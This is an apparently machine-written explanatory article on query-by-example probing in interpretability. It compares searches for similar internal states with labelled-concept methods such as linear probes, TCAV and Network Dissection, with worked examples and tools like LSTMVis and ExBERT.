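# Query-by-example probing of neural network representations

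## What a network's internal states are, and two ways to question them

Query-by-example probing is a family of methods for finding what a neural network has learned. An analyst picks one input, such as a sentence or a photograph, records the numbers the network computes on the way to its output, and searches a large collection for other inputs that produce similar numbers. Whatever those inputs have in common may be something the network represents. These methods belong to interpretability, the branch of machine learning that studies what happens inside trained networks. The usual alternative is the probe, a small classifier trained to detect a concept that researchers chose in advance. The choice between the two matters because a network learns whatever internal distinctions reduce its errors during training, including some that no person would have thought to look for.

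### Layers, tokens and internal states

A neural network processes its input in stages called layers. Each layer takes in lists of numbers, combines them using weights set during training, and passes new lists to the next layer. A language model first cuts its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token its own list. Many image models cut the picture into small squares called patches and give each patch its own list. A picture 224 pixels on a side, cut into squares of 16 pixels, yields 14 × 14 = 196 patches. An internal state is the list of numbers at one layer for one token, one patch or the input as a whole. Researchers also call it an activation, a hidden state or an embedding.

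Nearly all current language models use a design called the transformer. For these, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the step from one layer to the next, leaving out a rescaling operation, as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell), \qquad h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1})$$

Here $h_\ell$ holds the states of all the tokens after layer $\ell$. The attention term moves information between token positions, so the state at one word comes to carry information about the words around it. The MLP term, a small network inside the layer, transforms the state at each position separately. *Visually Analyzing Contextualized Embeddings* (Berger, 2020) uses a version of the language model BERT that has 12 layers and a state of 768 numbers for each word at each layer. In such a model, "handle" will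 usually have different states as a noun and as a verb. A sentence of seven words, at one token per word, has 7 × 12 = 84 states and 64,512 numbers in all.

Two numbers fix a point on a map, three fix a point in a room, and 768 fix a point in a space of 768 dimensions. Larger models use several thousand numbers per state. Nobody can picture a space with that many dimensions, but distance is calculated the same way as in three. For example, if states had only three numbers, (2, 1, 0) would be at distance 1 from (2, 2, 0) and at distance √42, about 6.5, from (−3, 0, 4). Analysts compare whole states rather than single coordinates because, as Barez and colleagues explain, one coordinate often responds to several concepts that a person would consider unrelated.

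### Starting from a concept or from an example

Suppose an analyst wants to know whether a language model represents the passive voice. In the confirmatory approach, the analyst starts by defining the concept, then labels a set of sentences as passive or not, records the model's internal states at one layer for each sentence, and trains a probe to predict the labels from those states. If the probe accurately labels sentences outside its training set, the states at that layer carry information about the passive.

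Labelling examples is the most expensive part of probing. *What are They Thinking?* (2026) reports probes for four concepts, using examples that a language model generated on request, but validation still took between 360 and 600 hand-labelled examples per concept. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that probing can identify only the concepts that researchers were already looking for. A larger budget would not remove this limit, which is also why Berger chose the word "confirmatory".

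In the exploratory way, the analyst chooses an input, records its state at some layer, and uses that state to query a reference corpus, which is a stored collection of inputs and their states. The inputs whose states are closest to the query are its neighbours. The analyst tries to say what the neighbours share only after finding them, so the answer can be something the analyst did not have in mind.

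A probe has an error rate, but a list of neighbours does not, and somebody has to interpret it. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) warn that researchers are biased towards finding human-like concepts in networks, and a list of loosely similar sentences leaves plenty of room for that bias. Using labels doesn't solve the problem, though. According to *Probing the Probes* (2025), people who train a probe on a target concept tend to assume that the probe has captured it and rarely check. Researchers scrutinise concept directions more when they find them without labels, presumably because those directions don't already have a name.

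### Where the phrase comes from

"Query by example" began as the name of a database language. In 1973 Moshe Zloof, a researcher at IBM, was asked, in very general terms, to think about how to make computers easier to use. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Moshe Zloof* (2007), Zloof traced the idea to earlier work in Israel on bids for public projects, when the firm hired temporary staff for a week or two to do the multiplication and addition for thick stacks of tables. He thought it would be enough to write one line of the calculation as an example. A user would put S under salary and C under commission and write S+C in a new column, and the computer would repeat the calculation for the whole database.

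In the finished language, the user fills in a blank table. *Other Relational Query Languages*, a textbook appendix, shows how to list the loans made at a bank's Perryridge branch. The user types "Perryridge" in the branch column and a print command in the loan-number column. *Query by Browsing* (Dix and Patrick, 1994) objected that this is "not really 'by example' at all", because the user must already be able to state the condition. In their system, the user looked through actual records, ticked some and crossed others, and the program inferred a rule that separated them. Zloof had already considered that sort of induction and rejected it, saying that it "never works". The language's name came from an IBM project called Programming by Example, which tried to generalise from sample programs.

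The sense of "query by example" that matters for neural networks comes from image search. *The QBIC System* (Flickner, Sawhney and colleagues, 1995) described an IBM program that searched pictures by their content. Flickner and colleagues argued that keyword search depends on a particular vocabulary and gives users no way to ask for images similar to a given one. QBIC stored measurements of each picture's colour, texture and shape, accepted an example image or a sketch, and ranked the collection by distance from it. It left users to decide what the pictures meant, on the principle that computers are good at measuring and people at interpreting. A sketch of a fish would return objects with a similar outline and miss fish with a different one.

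A search through a network's internal states follows this procedure, but the measurements come from training. QBIC's engineers chose their measurements (one was a colour histogram with 256 entries) and designed the distances to approximate human perception. Nobody chose the measurements in a trained network, so the ranking is evidence about what training produced. A match that seems odd to people, which would be a fault in an image search engine, may therefore be a discovery about the network.

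### One example has many properties

For example, the query might be the sentence "The parcel was left with a neighbour", with the state recorded at its last word. The sentence has seven words, is about a delivery, is in the passive voice and doesn't mention who left the parcel. The recorded word comes at the end of the sentence, names a person and follows a preposition. The query doesn't show which of these properties the search is for. The corpus might contain the following items, each with its state recorded at the word in italics.

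| Corpus sentence | About a delivery | Passive voice | Last word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Our courier drops *packages* at the depot | yes | no | no |
| The bill was blocked by the *senate* in March | no | yes | no |
| Cats sleep for most of the *day* | no | no | yes |
| The letter was handed to the *porter* | yes | yes | yes |

If the closest neighbours resemble the courier sentence, topic counts most in the state at that layer, and if they resemble the sentence about cats, position does. The sentence about the letter and the porter would probably be the nearest but least informative result, because it shares every property with the query and so can't show which one made it close. Useful neighbours resemble the query in one respect and differ from it in the others. The property that counts most can also change with depth. Berger describes BERT's first layer as mostly free of context, so a search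 there would probably return other occurrences of the word "neighbour", regardless of what the surrounding sentences were about.

Dix and Patrick ran into the same ambiguity in a worked example with a table of six bank customers. The user marks two customers who have exceeded their overdraft limits and are more than £100 overdrawn, but the program can find a shorter rule, because those two are also the only customers with the title "Mr". Dix and Patrick remark that this answer isn't wrong, since it explains the examples. To deal with the ambiguity, they let the user add more ticks and crosses, and they displayed the inferred rule so that the user could reject it.

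A search through internal states returns neighbours, and the analyst has to infer from them what rule they share. The search can at least keep the possible interpretations separate. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) describes an unlabelled search that compares internal states only by whether each coordinate is above or below its average. A single starting point yields several concepts, which the procedure merges only when their members overlap almost completely.

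### Three grades of unanticipated concept

An unanticipated concept is one that the analyst did not specify before the search and could not have named as its answer. Some of these concepts are much harder to discover than others.

The easiest case is a familiar concept that nobody expected the network to use. Sharkey and colleagues mention image models that identify fish by the fingers of the anglers holding them. A labelled dataset of fingers is easy to build, but few people would think of building one to study a fish classifier. They also cite a small transformer that learned to do modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, using a Fourier transform, a standard tool for splitting signals into waves. The mathematics was old, but researchers understood the strategy only in retrospect.

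A concept that appears in no label set, but that people recognise when they see it, is harder to anticipate. Neighbours of the parcel sentence might include "The keys are with the caretaker" and "We left the dog with my aunt". A reader soon sees that in each, somebody is looking after something while its owner is away, but a standard set of grammatical or topical labels is unlikely to have an entry for that. Dix and Patrick argued for their interface on similar grounds, that recognising the right query takes much less effort and knowledge than composing it. If the same is true of concepts, searching by example is most useful for concepts of this kind, because the analyst only has to recognise them.

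The hardest grade is a concept for which people have no word. Hewitt and colleagues give a possible example, AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game of its 2016 Go match against Lee Sedol. The move surprised experts, and they write that any general pattern behind it is still not understood. This grade is not sharply separated from the previous one. Hewitt and colleagues allow that a long description might be possible for any concept, and a word missing from one language can exist in another, such as the Dutch "gezelligheid", roughly a sociable cosiness. A workable test is whether people who study the examples can say, even clumsily, what they have in common.

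These grades require different evidence. An analyst who has noticed fingers, or caretakers, can write a definition, label fresh data and train a probe, which turns the exploratory finding into a confirmatory question. If no one can define the concept, no one can label data for it, so the evidence has to come from what people can do after seeing examples. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) extracted concepts that seemed to go beyond human knowledge from the chess program AlphaZero and showed four top grandmasters positions that exemplified them. All four got better at solving such positions. This is good evidence that people can learn a concept without a name for it, though it comes from four exceptional players in a game where a strong program can tell good moves from bad. Barez and colleagues call the study of concepts that do not fit human categories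 underexplored.

### Which methods need labels

A class label gives the answer a classifier should produce, such as "cardinal" for a photograph of one. A concept label marks a property that might be relevant to the answer, such as a red crest. Class labels usually come with the classifier's training data, but someone has to create concept labels for the purpose.

Some methods use class labels but no concept labels. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) calls this weak supervision, because the class labels guide which concepts form but people must work out afterwards what each concept means. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (2026) gives the example of ICE, in which the user picks a class, supplies images from it and sets the number of concepts to extract. Representative images then help people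 name the extracted concepts. Such a method can find concepts that nobody labelled, but only within a class that people have already defined.

| Method | Class labels | Concept labels |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | no | yes |
| Retrieving neighbours of a query | no | no |
| Explaining a classifier's prediction by its nearest training examples | yes | no |
| Prototypes, learned reference vectors with which a classifier compares its input | yes | no |
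| Clustering, which groups internal states that lie close together | only if done class by class | no |
| Sparse autoencoder, which rebuilds each state from a few entries of a learned dictionary | no | no |

The entries describe what the method needs, but training the network under study may have required more. An image classifier is trained on class labels, so its internal states reflect those classes even when the search uses no labels. Researchers also use concept labels when they measure how well an unlabelled method works, because the obvious score is how often it recovers known concepts, though this leaves out any concept that nobody has named.

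## Asking with a labelled concept dataset

Given labelled inputs and the network's internal states for them, researchers can check whether the states predict the label, whether pushing a state towards the concept would change the network's output, or whether a single coordinate is active where the concept appears. Three methods for making these checks were in use by 2017, and current work still builds on them.

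### Linear probes

For a concept that is either present or absent, the usual probe is logistic regression. It multiplies each number in the internal state $h$ by a weight, adds up the products and a constant $b$, and converts the total into a probability:

$$P(\text{concept} \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

Training adjusts the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ so that the probabilities fit the labels, without changing the network. Suppose that for states of three numbers, training gives $w$ = (2, −1, 0) and $b$ = −1. The total for the state (2, 1, 0) is 4 − 1 − 1 = 2, which converts to a probability of 0.88, so the probe classifies it as a yes. The total for the state (0, 1, 3) is −2, which converts to a probability of 0.12. The vector $w$ is called a concept direction because moving a state along it raises the probability.

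Accuracy is the share of inputs outside the training set that the probe labels correctly. It has to be higher than the score possible without the states. For example, if 90% of the test sentences are in the active voice, always answering "active" scores 90%. Accuracy well above that level means a flat boundary through the space of states separates most inputs with the concept from most without it.

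*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) traces the method to classifiers that recovered properties such as gender and tense from fixed word vectors. In 2016, three teams independently applied linear probes to the intermediate layers of deep networks. One team compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. Hewitt and Liang preferred to compare probes to craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill as well as the material.

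### Control tasks and selectivity

Skill is a problem because a state usually reveals which word it belongs to. A capable probe can memorise that "walk" is usually a verb, and score well on parts of speech without relying on anything the network computed about grammar. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang built control tasks. They gave each distinct word in the vocabulary a random part-of-speech tag, which it kept in every sentence, and trained the same kind of probe to predict these tags. Since the tags are arbitrary, the probe has to memorise them. Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

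$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on real labels} - \text{accuracy on random labels}$$

The probes were tested on ELMo, a language model that predates the transformers now in use, and there were 45 possible tags. The flexible probes in the table have a hidden layer, an extra stage of computation between the state and the answer.

| States | Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
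|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo, layer 1 | linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | flexible, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | flexible, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | linear | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| Untrained network | linear | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |

On layer 1, the large flexible probe beats the linear one by 0.1 points on the real tags, but it also learns almost all the random ones, so its score is weaker evidence about ELMo. Its mistakes suggest the same thing. It often tagged the "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural name, perhaps because it combined the final "s" with the signs of a proper name. Selectivity also changes the comparison between layers. Probes on layer 2 are slightly less accurate than those on layer 1 and barely beat those on an untrained network, yet they are the most selective of the three. Hewitt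 and Liang attribute this to word identity being harder to read from layer 2, which makes a probe there rely more on information the network derived from context.

Control tasks also have weaknesses. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that they don't resemble language, because "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but has only one tag in a control task. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a prompt-based probe scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. By that measure it was the least selective probe compared, but the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. The paper therefore questions whether success on random tags comes from the probe alone.

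The check is still in use, and Barez and colleagues include it in their 2026 review. A good control has to match the shortcut a probe might take. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict which states from a model's written-out reasoning will work when researchers transplant them. Earlier states work more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for one model and 0.263 for the other. AUROC is the chance that a probe ranks a random success above a random failure, so guessing scores 0.5.

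### Concept activation vectors

A probe can show that a network's state for a photograph contains information about stripes. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) presents a method for testing whether stripes matter when the network classifies the photograph as a zebra. The method uses a set of striped pictures and a set of random ones, and trains a linear classifier to separate the network's states for the two sets at one layer. The concept activation vector, $v$, is the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the striped pictures.

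The next step uses the network's score for "zebra", $h_k$, which it computes just before its final answer. For each zebra photograph $x$, with internal state $f(x)$, the sensitivity to stripes is

$$S(x) = \nabla h_k(f(x)) \cdot v$$

The gradient $\nabla h_k$ lists how fast the zebra score rises as each number in the state rises. If $v$ is (0, 0.6, 0.8) and the gradient for one photograph is (1, −1, 2), the sensitivity is −0.6 + 1.6 = 1.0, so a small push towards stripes raises the score. For another photograph with gradient (1, −2, 1) it is −0.4, and the same push lowers it. The TCAV score (for "testing with concept activation vectors") is the share of the class's inputs with positive sensitivity:

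$$\text{TCAV} = \frac{\text{number of zebra inputs with } S(x) > 0}{\text{number of zebra inputs}}$$

If 80 of 100 zebra photographs have positive sensitivity, the score is 0.8. The score depends only on the sign of each sensitivity, so a tiny positive value counts as much as a large one.

Any two sets of pictures produce a direction, even if both are random. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the training, typically 500 times, with new random pictures each time, and keep the concept only if its scores differ consistently from 0.5. Other versions of the test compare the concept's scores with those of random directions. In one layer of an image network, dots scored highly for zebras, but the test ruled them out. In the layers that passed, stripes always ranked first.

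To check the method against a known answer, Kim and colleagues trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written on them, some of which were wrong. They then tested the networks on pictures without captions to measure how much each relied on the image. TCAV scores closely tracked this reliance. Fifty people were also shown saliency maps, which highlight influential pixels, and asked whether the image or the caption was more important. They were right only 52% of the time, about as often as by guessing.

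A concept activation vector can also serve as a search query. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to the vector for "CEO", the top three showed pinstripes, an association that nobody had specified in the concept's labels.

### Network Dissection

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) worked with single units instead of directions. In the image networks they studied, a unit computes one number for each place in the picture, giving a coarse map of where the unit is active. They assembled a dataset labelled with 1,197 visual concepts, most of them marked pixel by pixel, and scored every unit against every concept.

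For each unit, the method finds the threshold that only 0.5% of its values exceed across all places and pictures. It then enlarges each map to the size of the picture and marks the region above the threshold, $M$. People have already marked the region $L$ that shows the concept. The score is the area the regions share, divided by the area they cover together, with both areas summed over the dataset:

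$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\sum |M \cap L|}{\sum |M \cup L|}$$

Suppose a unit's active regions cover 5,000 pixels, the lamps in the pictures cover 4,000, and 1,000 pixels belong to both. Together they cover 8,000, so the score is 0.125. Bau and colleagues call a unit a detector if it scores above 0.04. This unit would easily qualify, although 80% of its active area lies outside any lamp.

They also randomly rotated the space of states in one layer. A rotation loses no information, and a suitably adjusted network would give exactly the same answers, but the number of different concepts with a matching unit fell by 80%. So the match between single units and human concepts depends on the particular axes that training produced. A rotation also leaves every distance between states unchanged, so a nearest-neighbour search would return the same inputs before and after.

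Bau and colleagues then asked people to judge the labels, using only units that people could interpret. At the last of five convolutional layers, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels, compared with 91% of labels written by people. At the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%. Bau and colleagues attributed the poor result at the first layer to the dataset having too few colour and texture concepts to label units that people could describe.

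### A readable concept may be unused

A probe can detect information that the rest of the network doesn't use. For example, suppose a state has two numbers, and the second is 1 for passive sentences and −1 for active ones, but the rest of the network computes its output from the first number alone. A probe will identify the passive with 100% accuracy, even though changing the second number won't affect the output. This can happen because a probe has its own weights, which need not resemble anything in the later layers. Transformers also add to the previous state at each layer, so information can survive after the network has stopped using it.

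TCAV would give the passive a score of 0 in this example, since moving along the second coordinate never raises the output. Unlike a probe, TCAV tests whether a direction affects the output, but it tests only very small changes, and the direction may contain more than one concept. A stronger test is to transplant a state from one run of the network into another. In *Before the Word*, Cárdenas Piepereit (2026) gave three small language models descriptions of 200 objects without their names. In the middle layers, the state after a description resembled the state for the right name more than the states for other names. Transplanting the states of the whole description made the model more likely to produce the name, but transplanting a single state halfway through the network had little effect. Cárdenas Piepereit cautions that even a successful transplant shows only that a state can drive the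 output in an artificial setting, which may differ from how the model normally names things.

There is also reason to doubt some concept explanations of image classifiers. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) found that the concepts are often harder for a network to learn than the classes they are supposed to explain. One method explained "bathroom" by toilet, shower, countertop, bathtub and screen door. The scores, which measure how well a classifier ranks the right pictures first, were 43.3% for "bathroom", 39.9% for "toilet" and 11.1% for "bathtub". A network that recognises bathrooms much better than bathtubs probably does not recognise bathrooms mainly by their bathtubs.

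### What the labels buy

Another team can check a probe's error rate, and an analyst can use it to judge how far to trust the probe on new inputs. A score also makes a negative result informative. If a linear probe trained on plenty of examples does no better than chance, the concept is probably not linearly readable at that layer. By contrast, a list of neighbours with no passive sentences shows only that other properties counted for more in that search. Labels are also useful with unlabelled methods, for instance when researchers compare clusters with linguistic tags or sparse autoencoders with probes.

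A negative result holds only for the kind of probe that produced it. Hewitt and Liang also trained probes to find the word that each word depends on grammatically. After they tuned the probes for selectivity, the best flexible one scored 92.8% and the simpler one 91.0%, so the simpler probe seems unable to extract some of the information.

A long list of labels can make a confirmatory method partly exploratory. In *ConceptTracer*, Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner (2026) studied TabPFN, a network that makes predictions from tables of data. They gave it emergency-department records and tested its neurons, the single coordinates of its states, against 660 diagnosis codes and code groups. They shuffled the labels many times to estimate how strong an association chance alone would produce. Fewer than 1% of neurons had a significant and specific association with any code. When the task was to predict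 transfer to intensive care, some of the strongest associations were with depressive episodes. An analyst might well not have thought to test for depression, so this is a candidate for the easiest grade of unanticipated concept, a familiar one in an unexpected place.

The search can still find only concepts on its list. Knauer and colleagues dropped every code with fewer than 100 cases, so rare conditions could not appear. The list also affects the scores of the concepts on it. Knauer and colleagues define a neuron's "selectivity" for a concept as that concept's share of the neuron's total association with all the listed concepts, which differs from Hewitt and Liang's use of the term. If a neuron's associations with three concepts are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, its selectivity for the first is 0.5. Removing the third concept from the list raises that to 0.67, although the network has not changed.

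### What the labels cost

A longer list of concepts adds to the expense of labelling and is harder to use. When Ramaswamy and colleagues asked 125 people to find listed concepts in pictures, they recognised 71.7% of the concepts present with a list of 8, but 56.8% with a list of 32. Concept explanations helped people only a little in predicting the network's answer. With explanations that used 8 concepts, they were right 64.8% of the time, compared with 60.0% for people who saw only example pictures. The people who saw only example pictures were also faster.

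Someone also has to choose the categories. Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2024), in *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods*, call it an unfounded conjecture that categories chosen by people in advance will suit a neural network. They instead label neurons using a hierarchy of about 2 million classes derived from Wikipedia, so a label can be more general than any an annotator wrote down. But images are linked to the hierarchy only through the objects people have marked in them, so the method still misses properties that no annotator recorded.

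The most serious problem is that results change with the dataset. Ramaswamy and colleagues analysed one scene classifier with two collections of labelled pictures, ADE20K and Pascal. Network Dissection gave very different labels to 60 of the 123 neurons they compared. It labelled neuron 239 a pool-table detector with one collection and a horse detector with the other. These differences don't seem to be explained by neurons responding to several things, because the label from one collection usually fell below the 0.04 threshold in the other.

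Concept activation vectors were no more stable. Ramaswamy and colleagues built directions for 32 concepts from each of two picture collections, ADE20K and Pascal, and compared them by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. The average was below 0.1, and the two directions for "rock" were almost exactly at right angles. Yet the classifiers behind the directions worked reasonably well, with a mean AUROC of 0.92 on ADE20K and 0.88 on Pascal. So a good score on held-out pictures from the same collection doesn't show that a direction is the network's only, or best, direction for the concept. The collections also differ in content, with dogs appearing in 12.0% of the Pascal pictures and 0.5% of those in ADE20K.

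In *Explaining Explainability* (2024), Nicolson, Schut and colleagues studied what else a direction can pick up besides its intended concept, using artificial pictures in which they controlled every shape, colour and texture. A "striped" direction may also encode red, or it may mean stripes on the left side of the picture if that's where the examples had them. The choice of pictures without the concept also matters, and in a test on skin-cancer images, changing it altered the direction's meaning substantially. The researchers recommend building directions at several layers and checking how related concepts overlap.

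Two kinds of probe can disagree even with the same labels and the same states. Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, examined the claim that multilingual models work internally in English. One of their probes learns from labelled text which region of state space each language occupies, then checks which region a new state falls in. The other applies the model's final output step to an intermediate state and identifies the language of the resulting words. For Llama 3.1, the second probe still found a strong English signal at depths where the first favoured the language of the task. Agreement between the probes stayed low throughout the training of the two models the researchers followed. They can't say which probe is right, because nobody can observe a model's "internal language" directly. A search for neighbours also relies on where states lie,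 so its results should resemble the first probe's more than the second's.

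## Retrieving similar internal states from an example

To search for similar internal states, an analyst needs a network, a corpus and one example. The procedure has five steps:

1. Run every input in the corpus through the network and store the states, each with the text or picture it came from.
2. Choose a layer and the part of the example to search with, such as one token, a phrase, a region of a picture or a few coordinates of the state.
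3. Run the example through the network and record that part of its state as the query.
4. Score the stored states by their similarity to the query and keep the best, often the top 50.
5. Read the inputs behind the best matches and try to say what they share.

The search can find only what the corpus contains. In *Retrieval is Enough*, Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026) tried to identify the subjects of US congressional bills by having a language model search for similar states from general text. The corpus contained few legal documents, so none of the neighbours matched what the bills were about. Adding a small set of other legal documents solved the problem. A method that relies on a list of labels also misses concepts that aren't on the list, but filling a gap in the corpus takes less work because nobody has to label the new documents.

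The states at commas, articles and pronouns resemble one another closely and can fill the whole list of results, so Balasubramanian and Feizi let the search skip these tokens. But if a network stores information about a sentence in the state at its final full stop, a search that skips full stops will miss it.

### Matching phrases in LSTMVis

*LSTMVis* (Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2016) describes a search tool for LSTMs, networks that read a text one word at a time and update their state after each word. The tool starts from a phrase that the user selects, because the researchers found that showing the whole dataset at once "did little to reveal interpretable patterns on large datasets".

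The user also sets a threshold, $\ell$. A coordinate is "on" at a word if its value there is at least $\ell$. The tool collects the coordinates that stay on throughout the phrase into a set, $S_1$. Suppose the phrase is "a small boat", the threshold is 0.3 and each state has six coordinates:

| Word | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
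| small | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| boat | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.7 | −0.3 | 0.6 |

Coordinates 1, 2 and 6 stay on for all three words. Coordinate 3 is off at "a", coordinate 4 switches off at "small", and coordinate 5 is never on. So $S_1$ = {1, 2, 6}.

Any run of words in the corpus, from position $a$ to position $b$, is a candidate match. It gets its own set by the same rule:

$$S_2 = \{c : h_{t,c} \ge \ell \text{ for every } t \text{ from } a \text{ to } b\}$$

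Here $h_{t,c}$ is the value of coordinate $c$ at word $t$. The tool ranks candidates by $|S_1 \cap S_2|$, the number of coordinates the two sets share. It breaks ties by preferring fewer extra coordinates (a smaller $|S_1 \cup S_2|$), then by length.

| Candidate | $S_2$ | Shared | Extra | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the red door | {1, 2, 6} | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| every winter | {1, 2, 4, 6} | 3 | 1 | 2 |
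| some very good news | {1, 6} | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| has left | {3, 6} | 1 | 1 | 4 |

"Every winter" ranks above "some very good news" despite its extra coordinate, because matches are ranked by overlap first. The tool doesn't compare phrases word by word, so matches can easily be longer or shorter than the query. The result depends heavily on the threshold. At 0.5, only coordinate 6 would remain in $S_1$, and every run of words with that coordinate on would tie for first place before tie-breaks.

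The user can also require the coordinates to be off just before or just after the phrase. This removes coordinates that stay on for the whole sentence and so probably have little to do with the phrase. A corpus of a million words has too many runs to score, so the tool scores only those in which a minimum number of the $S_1$ coordinates are on. It then shows the 50 highest-scoring runs.

Strobelt and colleagues first tried the tool on an artificial language of nested brackets, where the right answer was known. When they selected text at the fourth level of nesting, the matches were also at the fourth level. They then trained a network with 650 coordinates per layer to predict the next word in newspaper text. Searching with "a very marked improvement" returned only noun phrases, although these began with different words, and searching with "has invited" returned verb phrases. Other searches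 followed the same pattern, with noun phrases retrieving almost only noun phrases.

They write that the tool is meant to provide clues and "cannot confirm or deny" a hypothesis, so they checked this one separately. They computed $S_1$ for every noun phrase and verb phrase in a labelled part of the corpus, then plotted the sets using principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which data vary most. The noun phrases and verb phrases fell into mostly separate regions.

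The plot is better evidence than a few searches because it covers all the labelled phrases, but it gives no error rate and no comparison with an untrained network. That comparison matters because Hewitt and Liang's results suggest that some of the separation may come from the words in the phrases rather than from anything the network learned about grammar. The researchers had also anticipated noun phrases as a concept, since they had already added grammatical labels to the display.

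Another experiment used a network trained on 219,000 chords from rock and pop songs. Single coordinates in this network switched on at the start of a familiar chord progression and off when it resolved. For text, single coordinates were rarely so easy to interpret, apart from a few that tracked quotation marks, brackets or commas.

The researchers also put the tool online, but only about 10% of visitors tried the demonstration, and most of those went no further than the datasets in the introductory video. Being able to search freely doesn't seem to be enough to get people exploring, at least when they have no question of their own about the network.

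### Searching by token or attention head

LSTMVis ignores how far a coordinate is above the threshold. *Seq2Seq-Vis* (2018), a debugging tool for translation and similar tasks, instead finds the stored vectors nearest to each state. The stored vectors are the states from 50,000 training sentences, and the tool shows each neighbour in the sentence it came from.

*ExBERT* (Hoover, Strobelt and Gehrmann, 2019) adapted the approach to transformers. It ranks the tokens in a corpus by the cosine similarity between their states and the query, and returns the top 50, with no threshold to set. The corpus has labels for parts of speech and grammatical roles. The ranking doesn't use them, but the tool counts how often each label occurs among the matches. A property with no label can't appear in these counts, although a person reading the matched sentences might still notice it.

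In their main example, the researchers hid the word "escape" in "The girl ran to a local pub to escape the din of her city" and searched *The Wizard of Oz* for internal states similar to BERT's at the gap. At the first layer, most matches were punctuation and determiners such as "the". Some verbs appeared at layer 5, and verbs dominated from layer 6. At the last layer, BERT's predictions for the gap included "see", "hear" and "breathe". An analyst who had searched only the first layer might have concluded that BERT's states held no information about the missing word.

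The tool can also search by attention head. Heads are parallel parts of a layer's attention step, each of which can draw information from different words. The version of BERT used here has 12 per layer. The tool scales each head's output to the same length and joins the outputs into one vector. To search with only some heads, it sets the others to zero in the query. If the scaled outputs have length 1, the similarity between query $q$ and corpus token $r$ is

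$$\cos(q, r) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{|H| \cdot n}} \sum_{i \in H} q_i \cdot r_i$$

where $H$ is the set of chosen heads, $n$ is the number of heads in the layer, and $q_i$ and $r_i$ are the outputs of head $i$. The fraction is the same for every token, so only the chosen heads affect the ranking. With two chosen heads, a token that scores 0.9 and 0.5 has a total of 1.4 and ranks above one that scores 0.6 and 0.7, whatever the other ten heads do.

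At layer 5, a search with all the heads already returned mostly verbs, although the state at the gap did not yet clearly mark a verb. In 18 of the 50 matches, the heads attended most to the verb's direct object, as they did to "din" in the query. This pattern led Hoover and colleagues to look for the head responsible, but no head did this alone. Heads 6 and 9 together found direct objects, but did not always distinguish them from determiners. The investigation used only one sentence and one children's novel.

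They also examined a head that always attends to the next word and so seems purely positional. When they searched with this head from the word "of", the matches were mainly other prepositions, often followed by a possessive such as "its". The head's output therefore also contained grammatical information, which someone who had classified the head as positional would probably not have tested for.

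### Searching by image region

For pictures, a query can be any region that the user highlights. *Interactive Visual Feature Search* (Ulrich and Fong, 2024) uses layers that produce a grid of states, one for each area of the picture. The tool shrinks the highlighted region to fit the grid and joins the states it covers into one long vector. It then slides a window of the same shape across the grid of every stored picture and ranks the positions by cosine similarity to the query. On a 7 × 7 grid, for example, a region two cells high and three wide fits in 6 × 5 = 30 positions. The window doesn't change size or rotate, so a larger or tilted version of the same object will match only if the network's states are still similar.

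Selecting a region of an example makes the query less ambiguous. Ulrich and Fong took a chest X-ray that a classifier had correctly identified as showing an enlarged heart. When they highlighted the heart, the closest matches were the hearts of other patients with the condition, and X-rays with the condition tended to score higher across the dataset. When they highlighted a lung in the same X-ray, the closest matches had mixed diagnoses, and X-rays with and without the condition scored almost the same. This suggests that the classifier's evidence comes from the heart, though the comparison starts from one patient's X-ray.

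The same kind of search can show what has changed inside a network. One image classifier tended to label vehicles on snow as snowmobiles or snowploughs, so other researchers edited its weights to make it treat snow like asphalt. A search with a picture of a vehicle on snow returned other objects on snow and ice before the edit, and cars on asphalt after it.

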